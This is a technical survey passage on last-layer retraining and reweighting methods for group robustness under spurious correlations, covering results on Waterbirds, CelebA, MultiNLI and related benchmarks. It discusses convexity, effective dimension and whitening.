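Here p is the probability that the first-stage network gives to the correct label, n_y is the number of held-out examples with that label, and γ is a tuning constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of an example with the same label and p = 0.9. Rare groups receive more weight because the network often misclassifies them, and Hill and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to this implicit balancing.

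### Constraints on the last layer

The second stage can also enforce a statistical constraint. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA by ERM, froze it, and fitted a new last layer with a penalty for violating equalised odds. The penalty adds two differences between men and women, one in the predicted probability of "blond" for people who are not blond, and the other in the predicted probability of "not blond" for people who are blond.

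As written in the paper, the penalty divides each sum by the number of all men or all women, not by the number with the relevant label. The result is proportional to the intended difference only if both sexes have the same mix of labels. A balanced dataset guarantees this, which is another reason to combine the penalty with balancing.

The table gives the equalised-odds gap, averaged over 20 runs. To compute the gap, we compare how often the model predicts "blond" for men and for women, first among people whose true label is blond and then among those whose true label is not blond. The gap is the larger of these two differences.

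| Parameters trained | Data | Penalty | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Training set | Yes | 0.0 points | 49.9 points | 91.4% |
| Last layer | Validation set | No | 30.8 points | 32.7 points | 91.3% |
| Last layer | Balanced set | No | 10.0 points | 20.7 points | 90.8% |
| Last layer | Validation set | Yes | 17.7 points | 15.3 points | 90.1% |
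| Last layer | Balanced set | Yes | 3.1 points | 10.7 points | 89.2% |

The whole network fitted every training image, so it met the constraint on the training set but violated it badly on new data. The last layer alone could not fit them all, so the penalty had an effect. Balancing the data and adding the penalty each narrowed the test gap. Combining them worked best, though it lowered accuracy by about two points. The combination still overfitted somewhat, with a test gap more than three times its training gap.

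The balanced set has 1,569 images per group, which is the total number of blond men in the training and validation sets. The network had therefore already seen most of the set's images of blond men. The paper also reports that the same approach worked when the researchers updated a block of earlier layers instead of the last one, so the small size of the last layer may not be what prevents overfitting.

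*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) introduces DARE, a method for fitting a constrained last layer for use in environments absent from the training data. DARE first rescales the frozen features within each training environment so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It then trains one linear classifier on all the environments, constrained to give every class the same probability for an input with any training environment's average features. This constraint prevents differences between the training environments' averages from affecting the predictions. For a new environment, DARE uses the average of the training environments' rescalings.

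DARE matched or outperformed earlier methods on frozen features. Several of those methods had not beaten ERM when used to train whole networks, but often beat it on frozen features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also reports a benefit from whitening features before fitting a classifier, which is the kind of rescaling that DARE uses.

### The premises of the argument

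The case for expecting two-stage methods to succeed where weights and constraints fail in large networks rests on five premises:

1. The frozen features contain the information that the target distribution requires, in a form that a small model can use.
2. The fault in the ERM network lies mainly in how its last layer weighs those features.
3. A small model is less able to interpolate its training data.
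4. The small model's objective is convex, provided that the loss and the penalty are convex.
5. Data that the network did not see in the first stage give an honest picture of how its features behave on new inputs.

Each premise concerns a different part of the target loss T = (T − N) + (N − C) + (C − M) + M. Freezing most of the network limits which models training can reach, so it could raise M, the lowest achievable value of the corrected objective. M stays low if the features hold enough information about the bird. Otherwise, no choice of weights in the second stage can make up for the missing information.

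If retraining the last layer is enough, there is no need to correct the large network itself, where example weights lose their effect and strong penalties are hard to optimise. But retraining the last layer might not be enough, even if the network's features contain the necessary information. For example, a network might combine bird and background so thoroughly in every feature that no linear classifier could use one without the other.

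Limiting the model's ability to interpolate addresses overfitting, the term N − C. When the model cannot fit every example, the example weights also influence which ones it fits best. Convexity addresses optimisation failure, the term C − M, because it prevents training from getting stuck in a poor solution.

Held-out data address a kind of overfitting that a small model alone cannot prevent. Suppose the network has memorised a training photograph of a waterbird on land. Its features for that photograph may resemble those of any other waterbird, so a last layer that relies on the background could still classify it correctly. A new photograph of a waterbird on land would expose this reliance, because the network has not memorised it. Independent data also make mathematical guarantees easier to prove. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that classical theory for small models applies to the second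 stage once the features are fixed.

Not every two-stage method relies on all five premises. Kang and colleagues, for instance, reused the training images in the second stage. None of the premises concerns T − N, the error from choosing the wrong weights or constraint, so a two-stage method can still minimise the wrong objective.

### How small the last layer is

A two-class last layer on a ResNet-50 has 4,098 parameters, with 2,048 weights and one intercept for each class. The layers below it have about 23.5 million, over 5,700 times as many. Only the difference between the two classes' scores affects the prediction, so a logistic regression needs just 2,049 parameters.

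The last layer is small for a neural network, but not relative to the amount of data. A linear classifier with 2,048 features and an intercept can generally fit any labelling of up to 2,049 examples. The balanced selections of about 500 images from Waterbirds and 728 from CelebA are well below this limit, so an unregularised last layer could interpolate them too. The 1.2 million images of stylised ImageNet are far above it, and Kirichenko and colleagues used no regularisation there. Whether the premise about interpolation holds therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model.

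### When the second stage is convex

With frozen features, the score is a linear function of θ and b. The logistic loss is convex in the score, so a sum of these losses with positive weights is convex in θ and b. Adding an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty keeps it convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum, as it did in An and colleagues' example of reweighting.

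Training on a convex objective can still be slow, because a strong penalty can force small steps. But storing the features makes it practical to use the whole dataset at every step, as Mao and colleagues did, and doing so removes the noise from small batches. Zhang and colleagues made a related argument for starting from rich features, which leave less to learn during training on the penalised objective.

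A constraint on a linear model may not be convex, however, even when the loss is:

| Penalty or constraint on a linear last layer | Convex? |
|---|---|
| Highest average loss of any group | Yes |
| Squared difference between two groups' average scores | Yes |
| Equal class probabilities at each environment's average features (DARE) | Yes |
| Difference between two groups' average losses | Not in general |
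| Difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities | Not in general |
| IRMv1 | Not in general |

The DARE constraint is convex because the class probabilities are equal exactly when the scores are equal, and equal scores are a linear condition on the parameters. The penalty in Mao and colleagues' equalised-odds experiment compares predicted probabilities, so their second stage was not convex. They also tested a convex version that minimises the highest group loss. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.3% on CelebA, compared with 39.3% for the same objective applied to the whole network.

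A penalty on the difference in loss between groups can trap training, as an example with one parameter shows. Suppose each of two groups has one example with a positive label. The single feature is 2 in one group and 1 in the other, and the score is θ times the feature. The difference between the logistic losses is zero at θ = 0, rises to 0.19 near θ = 0.9, and falls back towards zero as θ grows. If the objective is the average loss plus λ times this difference, any λ above 1.5 makes θ = 0 a local minimum. Gradient descent with small steps from there makes no real progress, and the model gives both examples a probability of about 50%, even though a large θ would bring both the loss and the penalty close to zero.

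The earlier IRMv1 example had the same kind of trap. That model was already linear, so freezing the network would not have removed the trap, but trying many starting points would then have taken little compute.

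## Overfitting in the second stage

A last layer with 2,048 features can interpolate a few hundred images, but in practice it often generalises well from so few. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, used half of each validation set for retraining and kept the other half for choosing settings. On CelebA this left about 92 images per group for retraining, or 368 in total. The retrained last layer still reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%.

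Even fewer examples from the worst group can still help. In another experiment, they cut the 92 blond men to 23, replaced the rest with blond women, and made similar cuts in the other three datasets. On average, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the full improvement over ERM. Some of that gain comes from balancing the classes, but 23 photographs would be very little data if the model effectively had 2,048 free parameters.

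### Features and effective dimension

Features that rise and fall together give a linear model little more freedom than a single feature would. Principal component analysis measures this by finding the directions in which the features vary most. If three directions account for nearly all the variance, the features are close to three-dimensional, however many the network computes.

The other directions still exist, and an unregularised linear model can use them to fit noise. A penalty makes this expensive, because a direction with little variance needs a large parameter to affect the score. For squared error with an ℓ2 penalty of strength τ, the effective number of parameters is

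Σ vⱼ / (vⱼ + τ),

where vⱼ is the variance along direction j. Suppose three directions have a variance of 100 each and the other 2,045 have a variance of 0.001 each. With τ = 0.1 the sum is about 23, and as τ approaches zero it returns to 2,048. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because it learns the high-variance directions first. Effective dimension therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the features.

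An experiment by LaBonte and colleagues suggests that last layers often stay far from interpolation in practice. They fine-tuned the last layer on only the held-out examples with the highest loss. Its accuracy on those examples was then 25% for CelebA and below 1% for CivilComments and MultiNLI. They conclude that no last layer could fit these examples unless the features changed, but too little training would also produce these figures.

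### The weight that equalises class errors

*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) calculates how much a last layer overfits when it has fewer features than examples, but not vastly fewer. In the paper's model, the features of each class are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, and the two classes are centred at μ and −μ. The length of μ is the signal strength s. The last layer minimises squared error, with a weight on each example of the smaller class. The results hold as the number of features d and the number of examples n grow with a fixed ratio δ = d/n.

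Let π be the smaller class's share of the data. The usual weight is r = (1 − π)/π, which gives both classes the same total weight. The weight that makes their test errors equal is

r + (r − 1)·δ / (2π − δ),

and the error of both classes is then

Q(s²·√(1 − Δ) / √(Δ + s²)), with Δ = δ / (4π(1 − π)).

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the equalising weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. The table gives the test errors for s = 2, calculated from the paper's equations.

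| Method | Error on smaller class | Error on larger class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Downsampling the larger class | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The larger weight, 7 rather than 4, compensates for overfitting. Each training example influences the fit, so the gap between its score and its label is smaller than for a new example. The average gap on training data is half the gap on new data for the smaller class, and seven-eighths for the larger class because each example there has less influence. Training sets the intercept so that the total weighted gaps of the two classes balance. If the average gaps on new data are equal, a weight of 7 on the smaller class balances the totals, since 0.2 × 7 × 1/2 and 0.8 × 7/8 are both 0.7. A weight of 4 would be right if neither gap were smaller on training data.

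Downsampling also equalises the errors, but at a much higher level. It keeps only 40% of the data, which raises the ratio of features to examples from 0.2 to 0.5. Large networks that fit all their training data often do better with downsampling than with reweighting, but in this model reweighting does better. The two methods become equivalent as δ approaches zero.

Stromberg and colleagues say the weight of 7 strongly outperforms the usual one at these settings, but by their equations it lowers the worst-class error by only about 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is much larger when the classes are harder to separate. With s = 1, raising the weight from 4 to 7 lowers the worst-class error from 27.0% to 23.5%. The extra weight can do harm when the classes are well separated. Above a signal strength of about 3.6, the unweighted model has the lower worst-class error, though both errors are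 below 0.2%.

### When no weight is enough

The formula has no solution once δ reaches 2π, which happens when the smaller class has at most half as many examples as there are features. This is due to the same shrinking gaps. The fractions by which the gaps shrink, summed over all training examples, equal the number of features. With 1,000 examples and 200 features, the gaps shrink by 1/2 for the 200 examples of the smaller class and by 1/8 for the 800 of the larger class, so each class contributes 100 to the sum.

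Equal errors always require this even split, so the smaller class has to contribute half the number of features. Each example can contribute at most 1, and does so only when the model fits it exactly. With 400 features, all 200 examples of the smaller class would have to contribute 1 each, which would take an infinite weight. With more features, the smaller class keeps the higher error at any weight. Weights then fail for much the same reason as in an interpolating network, except that the model needs to interpolate only the smaller class. Downsampling also reaches its limit at 400 features, where the reduced dataset has as many examples as features.

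Whether real last layers are near this limit depends on how one counts dimensions. The Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds. With d = 2,048, the smaller class would need more than 1,024 examples, so no weight could equalise the errors, but two waterbirds would be enough if the effective dimension were 3.

### Tests on photographs

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on a ResNet-34, a smaller network than ResNet-50, with up to 512 features. They fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, then retrained the last layer with squared error on ten random samples of held-out images at each sample size. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of people have it. The other was to tell aeroplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes cut to 9% of the data.

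They set d to the number of principal directions that together capture 99% of the variance, which was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10. With 20 images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 for CelebA instead of the usual 3.8, and 21.5 for CIFAR-10 instead of 10.1. With 1,000 CelebA images, it gives almost exactly the usual weight. If d were 512, the formula would have no solution even with 1,000 images.

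The best weight did increase as the samples shrank. With 20 CelebA images, the formula's weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual weight, though it did not exactly match the best one. The formula's weight was closer to the best one on CIFAR-10, but those results are noisy because a sample of 20 contains only one or two aeroplanes. With 1,000 CelebA images, neither the formula's weight nor the usual one was optimal, which the researchers attribute to a slight shift between validation and test data or to poor generalisation.

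A harder pair of classes, deer and horses, had an effective dimension of 9. With 20 images and a 17% minority, δ is 0.45, which is above the limit of 0.34, so no weight is expected to equalise the errors. In the experiment, weights of up to 60 failed to equalise them.

The 99% threshold is a rule of thumb, as the paper acknowledges, and the theory assumes equal noise in every direction, whereas real features have very unequal variances. The tests also covered classes, not groups of examples that share both a label and an attribute. For groups, LaBonte and colleagues compared sampling the small groups more often with discarding examples from the large ones. Resampling did better on three of the four benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, and discarding did better on CelebA, by 1.1 points. This only weakly supports keeping the data, because results varied by about as much between repeated runs.

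### Why retraining works

Hill and colleagues asked why retraining helps at all. Their initial theory combined two known effects. The first is neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all training examples in a class towards their average. The largest group dominates that average, so the original last layer would be biased. The second is that gradient descent on separable data converges towards the max-margin classifier. Held-out examples do not collapse in the same way, so retraining on them would then lead towards a max-margin classifier that might rely less on the spurious feature.

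Their experiments did not support either step. They measured the spread of features within classes relative to the distance between class averages. This ratio did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The ratios for training and held-out data also stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

Margins did not explain the improvement either. The correlation between a group's minimum margin in the held-out data and its test accuracy was below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds, about 0.5 in CelebA and near zero in CivilComments. After ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer was still far from the max-margin direction. Weights can therefore still affect the second stage when the last layer has enough parameters to interpolate, because ordinary training stops long before the limit in which the weights have no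 effect.

Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance of the training and held-out sets separately, setting the ratio of minority to majority examples in each class to values between 0.05 and 1. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant. They compared retraining against ERM on all the data, including the held-out examples. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, and accuracy fell when the held-out balance was worse.

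They also report that worst-group accuracy after retraining closely tracked that of ERM across these ratios. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, accuracy declined as the groups approached equal size, so making the groups equal is not always best. The Waterbirds and CelebA results also held for a Swin Transformer, which has a quite different design.

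### Class-balanced retraining

These results change how we should interpret methods that seem to work without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on held-out data balanced by class instead of by group, and on two datasets this did about as well as using group labels. The group counts may explain why. In the table, the shares come from the validation sets and the last three columns give worst-group accuracy.

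| Dataset | Smallest group's share | Its share with equal classes | No balancing | Equal classes | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 20.9% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation set also balances the groups, because each kind of bird already appears equally often on both backgrounds. On CivilComments, it nearly balances the groups. On CelebA, blond men still make up only 3% of the class-balanced data, and accuracy is well below that achieved with group labels. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so balancing them changes nothing.

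LaBonte and colleagues reported a more surprising result, which they called a "free lunch". They split the training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than after class-balanced training on the full set, even though both parts had the same group imbalance.

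Hill and colleagues attribute much of this gain to a poor baseline. The comparison network was trained with classes balanced by upsampling, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining mostly recovered the accuracy that better class balancing would have given from the start. Without class balancing, retraining on data with the original group mix did no better than ERM on any of the four datasets. Still, retraining is useful for anyone who has only the finished network, and in a few cases it beat the best ERM model by more than the variation between runs.

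Unseen data also matter, however. LaBonte and colleagues tried the same class-balanced retraining on examples that the network had already learned.

| Data for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (class-balanced ERM) | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Training examples already seen | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Held-out part of the training set | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

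The last row gives the best of four splits, so it slightly overstates performance. On three datasets, retraining helped only when it used examples that the network had not seen. This fits the argument that memorised examples give a new last layer little to correct. Together, the two papers suggest that retraining needs both unseen examples and a better balance. On MultiNLI, holding out data reduced performance, perhaps because the network needed all the data to learn good features.

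### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Automatic Feature Reweighting tries to improve the group balance by using the first network's mistakes. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set and use the other 20% to retrain the last layer. The weight μᵢ of each held-out example is proportional to e^(−γpᵢ) / n_yᵢ, where pᵢ is the first network's probability for the correct label, n_yᵢ is the number of held-out examples with that label and γ is the tuning constant. The weights add up to 1, and the new last layer minimises

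Σ μᵢ·ℓᵢ + λ·‖φ − φ₀‖²,

where φ contains its parameters and φ₀ those of the original last layer. The penalty limits overfitting by keeping the new layer close to the old one. With γ = 0 the weights only balance the classes, so the method becomes class-balanced retraining. On Waterbirds this alone gave a significant improvement over ERM.

A larger γ concentrates the weight on fewer examples. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability near 1 for 95% of 959 held-out images, a fifth of the Waterbirds training set, and near 0 for the rest. If we ignore the class factor, the effective sample size is about 454 at γ = 2, 87 at γ = 4 and 53 at γ = 6, then levels off at 48, the number of images the network got wrong. Qiu and colleagues also found that the effective sample size on Waterbirds fell steeply up to about γ = 6 and changed little after that. Worst-group accuracy was close to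 its best at γ = 6. At higher values it declined slightly and varied more between runs, but it stayed well above ERM up to γ = 30, the highest value they tried.

The method reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 82.0% on CelebA, compared with 92.9%, 74.7% and 88.3% for Deep Feature Reweighting, which uses group labels. The method falls short on CelebA because blond women, the group with the second-lowest accuracy, outnumber blond men by about 14 to 1, and a blond man and a blond woman receive the same weight if the network gives the same probability for both, whatever the value of γ.

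Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best weights from the first network's predictions and the true labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Weights based on the true groups raised worst-group accuracy to about 86%. These results support Hill and colleagues' view that the method works by balancing groups indirectly, and show how well it can balance them without further information.

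When group labels are very scarce, using them only for tuning is safer than training on them. With group labels for just five Waterbirds images, Deep Feature Reweighting overfitted so badly that it did worse than ERM. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which uses the labels only for tuning, achieved nearly its full improvement. On CelebA, with plentiful labels, Deep Feature Reweighting did better than Automatic Feature Reweighting.

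### Why last layers favour high-variance features

Regularisation helps a last layer avoid fitting noise, but it also affects which real features the layer uses. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (September 2026) shows that both the max-margin classifier and ℓ2-regularised logistic regression prefer directions with high variance. Suppose direction k has variance vₖ and the model's parameter for it is θₖ. Its typical effect on the score is uₖ = θₖ√vₖ, so the squared length of the parameter vector is

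Σ θₖ² = Σ uₖ² / vₖ.

An ℓ2 penalty keeps this sum small, and the max-margin classifier minimises it for a given margin. If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird's shape has a variance of 1, using the background adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the sum for the same effect on the score. The model may then rely on the background even if the bird's shape predicts the label better.

Whitening removes this preference. Whitened features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so the sum becomes Σ uₖ², which weights all directions equally. Standardisation, which scales each feature separately to variance 1, is not enough. If 100 standardised features all carry the same information about the background, together they form one direction with a variance of 100.

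The paper tested this with class-balanced logistic regression on frozen features, without using group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also improved accuracy significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature may not have high variance. The results were similar with newer networks, except that standardisation matched whitening on CelebA.

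Whitening helps less when a method already balances the groups. It improved Deep Feature Reweighting and Automatic Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds but made no significant difference to either on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds validation set in these experiments had the same strong correlation as the training set and contained only 13 waterbirds on land. Each balanced selection for Deep Feature Reweighting therefore had 52 images, compared with about 500 in the usual version, so the gain may not carry over to larger held-out sets.

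### Where whitening fails

Whitening corrects for a feature's variance but not for how well it predicts the label. The paper proves, for a simple model with more features than examples, that the whitened max-margin classifier relies mostly on the core feature. With the settings of the paper's simulation, where the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the core feature has about 46 times as much influence on the score as the spurious one. But the proof assumes that both features are equally noisy. If the core feature's noise has a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the same derivation gives the spurious feature about twice as much influence as the core one.

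Whitening can also cause overfitting when there are about as many features as examples. It relies on variances estimated from the sample, and with so little data the estimates for some directions are close to zero. If 900 features are pure noise with a true variance of 1, for example, the smallest variance estimated in any direction from 1,000 examples is about 0.003. Whitening stretches that direction about twentyfold, and the classifier can then use it to fit individual labels.

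When there are more features than examples, the squared length of the noise parameters is, in theory, proportional to ψ/(ψ − 1), where ψ is the number of noise features divided by the number of examples. This factor falls from 11 at ψ = 1.1 to 2 at ψ = 2. Consistent with this, accuracy in the simulation's shifted test environment was poor when there were as many noise features as examples, and better with fewer or more noise features.

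The remedy is shrinkage, which makes the smallest estimated variances less extreme before whitening. The paper uses whitening with shrinkage in its main experiments. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it did slightly better on average than plain whitening, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both training sets have more than twice as many images as features, so neither is close to the point where plain whitening fails.

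## Whether the large model already has the needed features

Whitening, balancing and regularisation change how a last layer uses its features, but none of them can supply a feature that the frozen network does not compute. For a core feature such as the bird in Waterbirds, there are three possibilities:

- The frozen layer has no information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found the core feature hard to recover only in extreme cases, where a much simpler spurious feature predicted every training label.
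- The layer has the information, but it is weak or noisy. A linear model can amplify a weak feature, but any noise in the same direction grows with it.
- A linear model can read the bird easily, and the original last layer simply gave it too little weight.

The usual test is to refit the last layer on plenty of unseen, group-balanced data. High worst-group accuracy means a linear model can extract the core feature. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the feature may be missing or noisy, extracting it may take a nonlinear model, or the new layer may have overfitted a small held-out set.

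### ERM and group DRO after the same refit

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used this test to find out whether group DRO learns better features than ERM or only a better last layer. They trained networks with each method, then refitted each network's last layer by Deep Feature Reweighting. Besides the four usual benchmarks, they used two harder ones, FMOW and CXR-14. FMOW consists of satellite images in 62 classes of building or land use, grouped by region of the world. CXR-14 consists of chest X-rays, where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a model can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

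The image networks were ResNet-50s, except for a DenseNet-121 for the X-rays, and the text network was BERT. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Izmailov and colleagues report for ERM and early-stopped group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| CelebA | 44% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| FMOW | 31% | 42% | 33% | 43% |
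| MultiNLI | 67% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| CivilComments | 61% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

Group DRO led ERM by up to 47 points before the refit and by at most two points after it. Izmailov and colleagues had tuned group DRO, but not ERM, for worst-group accuracy, so tuning does not explain why ERM did so well. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO models except on FMOW, where the held-out images, like the test images, are more recent than the training images. Group DRO therefore seems to help mainly by weighting the features better in its last layer.

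On the X-rays, refitting the ERM network raised the worst-group AUC only from 0.69 to 0.72. The original last layer apparently already weighted its features about as well as it could, so most of the remaining error must come from something else.

### Architecture, pretraining and regularisation

ERM and group DRO could have learned equally incomplete features. To see how much better features could get, Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on FMOW and the X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose almost linearly with average accuracy on data like the training set. On FMOW, a small ConvNext (a newer convolutional network) with more pretraining data reached 50.6%, about eight points above the refitted ResNet-50, whereas changing the training method had made a difference of only a point or two.

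Pretraining accounts for much of the success on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 that was not trained on the Waterbirds training images reached 88.2% once its last layer was fitted to the validation set, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. A large ConvNext pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird species are classes in ImageNet-22k, so a good result on Waterbirds is weak evidence that ERM can learn a core feature from misleading data. On each of the other three image datasets, training on that dataset improved every network's features. On CelebA, the best result was 88.3% without this training and 92.2% with it.

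Strong regularisation, which group DRO needs, did little to improve the features. On CelebA, ERM without an ℓ2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted, about five points below the best penalty strength, but the highest afterwards. Choosing a first-stage network by its accuracy before refitting can discard the one that would be best afterwards. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore refits a last layer for every candidate network before choosing between them.

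Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, could do harm. On FMOW, blending pairs of images lowered the refitted model's accuracy from 42% to 30%, perhaps because it made detailed satellite images too hard to learn from.

### Environments absent from training

Rosenfeld and colleagues asked the same question about environments that never appeared in training. They used DomainBed, a set of benchmarks in which a model might learn from photographs and paintings and then have to classify sketches. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 by ERM on the training environments, froze it, and then fitted a logistic regression to examples from every environment, including the unseen one but excluding the test images.

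This classifier was 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. It was usually almost as accurate as a whole network trained on all the environments, though the gap was about five points in a few cases. Features from the pretrained network without fine-tuning gave lower accuracy, so ERM had improved the features, and having a large number of them was not enough by itself.

However, training the classifier required labels from the target. The experiment shows that a good last layer exists for these features, but it doesn't show that any reweighting or constraint would find that layer from the training environments alone. In the earlier breakdown of the target loss, M can be low while T − N, the extra loss from a wrong objective, stays high.

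### Core features that are noisier than spurious ones

ERM may also learn the core feature too weakly for a refit to recover it. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that how well ERM learns the core feature depends on two kinds of noise. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot explain, such as a mistaken diagnosis. Spurious noise is how loosely the spurious feature follows the label in training. Waterbirds is favourable, with 5% spurious noise and few wrong labels. Colored MNIST is unfavourable because the digit disagrees with 25% of the labels and the colour with only about 15%.

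A linear example shows why the noise matters. Let the core signal have variance 1, and let the label be this signal plus core noise of variance c. In training, the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance u. In the target distribution, only the noise remains. The lowest training error comes from giving the two features the weights

u / (c + u) for the core feature,
c / (c + u) for the spurious feature.

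Suppose that the network has room for only one feature and learns this mixture. A refit can then only rescale it. If the core signal has a small share, the refit has to scale the mixture up, which also amplifies the spurious noise. With the best rescaling, the squared error on the target is

c + c² / (u + c²),

where c is the unavoidable part. If c is 0.01 and u is 0.1, the error is 0.011, only 10% above the minimum. If the two values are swapped, the error is 0.6, six times the minimum.

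Ye and colleagues prove similar bounds for two-layer linear networks with more features. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting approaches a value no more than 1 + c/u times the minimum. If the core noise is larger, the error can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with c/u. Both results assume unlimited training data, so collecting more data from the same distribution would not solve the problem.

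They tested this on Dominoes, a dataset of images with a CIFAR-10 photograph (the core feature) in the top half and a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) in the bottom half. They compared refitted accuracy before and after ERM training of a pretrained network. Training raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy and lowered it by up to 12 points when it was much noisier. For a given amount of core noise, training also helped less when the digits were less noisy, which would not be expected if memorising wrong labels were the only cause of the loss.

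Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some features that the labels cannot influence:

1. Take a pretrained network and compute the main directions of variation in its features on the training set, without using labels.
2. Freeze these directions as a fraction p of the final features.
3. Train a second copy of the network by ERM to supply the remaining features, with one linear layer on top of both sets.
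4. Refit that linear layer on held-out data.

The finished model has about twice as many parameters as the original. Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels in Waterbirds, and the next table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting. The groups here are the two backgrounds, so the figures are not comparable with those in other tables.

| Core noise | p = 0 (ERM) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (pretrained only) |
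|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The held-out labels used for refitting were also noisy, but this affected all four columns, so it cannot explain why only ERM fell so far. With 10% core noise, the pretrained features alone did as well as any mixture. Most of the benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes from not overwriting good pretrained features, which matters more on this dataset than on most.

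Giving more weight to misclassified examples made results worse. Just Train Twice, which does this, reached only 78.6% at 10% core noise, probably because many of the examples it emphasised were mislabelled. Rich Feature Construction also uses the mistakes of earlier networks to find new features, so it might have the same weakness.

### Features that a linear layer cannot separate

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied Deep Feature Reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To create malignant examples with patches, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for refitting the last layer and 479 for testing. The table gives test accuracy.

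| Group | ERM | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction showed that the refitted model sometimes still responded to the patch. Le and colleagues found features that responded only to the lesion, features that responded only to the patch or to irrelevant areas, and mixed features. Mixed features responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The new layer discarded 96% of the features but kept some mixed ones.

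However, the accuracies suggest a different problem. The ERM model did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so it was probably not treating the pasted patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Malignant cases were only 12% of the training set, which alone could explain the low accuracy on them. After the refit, a patch made both classes easier to recognise. The pasted patches may look different from the real ones, in which case the new layer could have learned from its 60 examples to tell them apart. Le and colleagues warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

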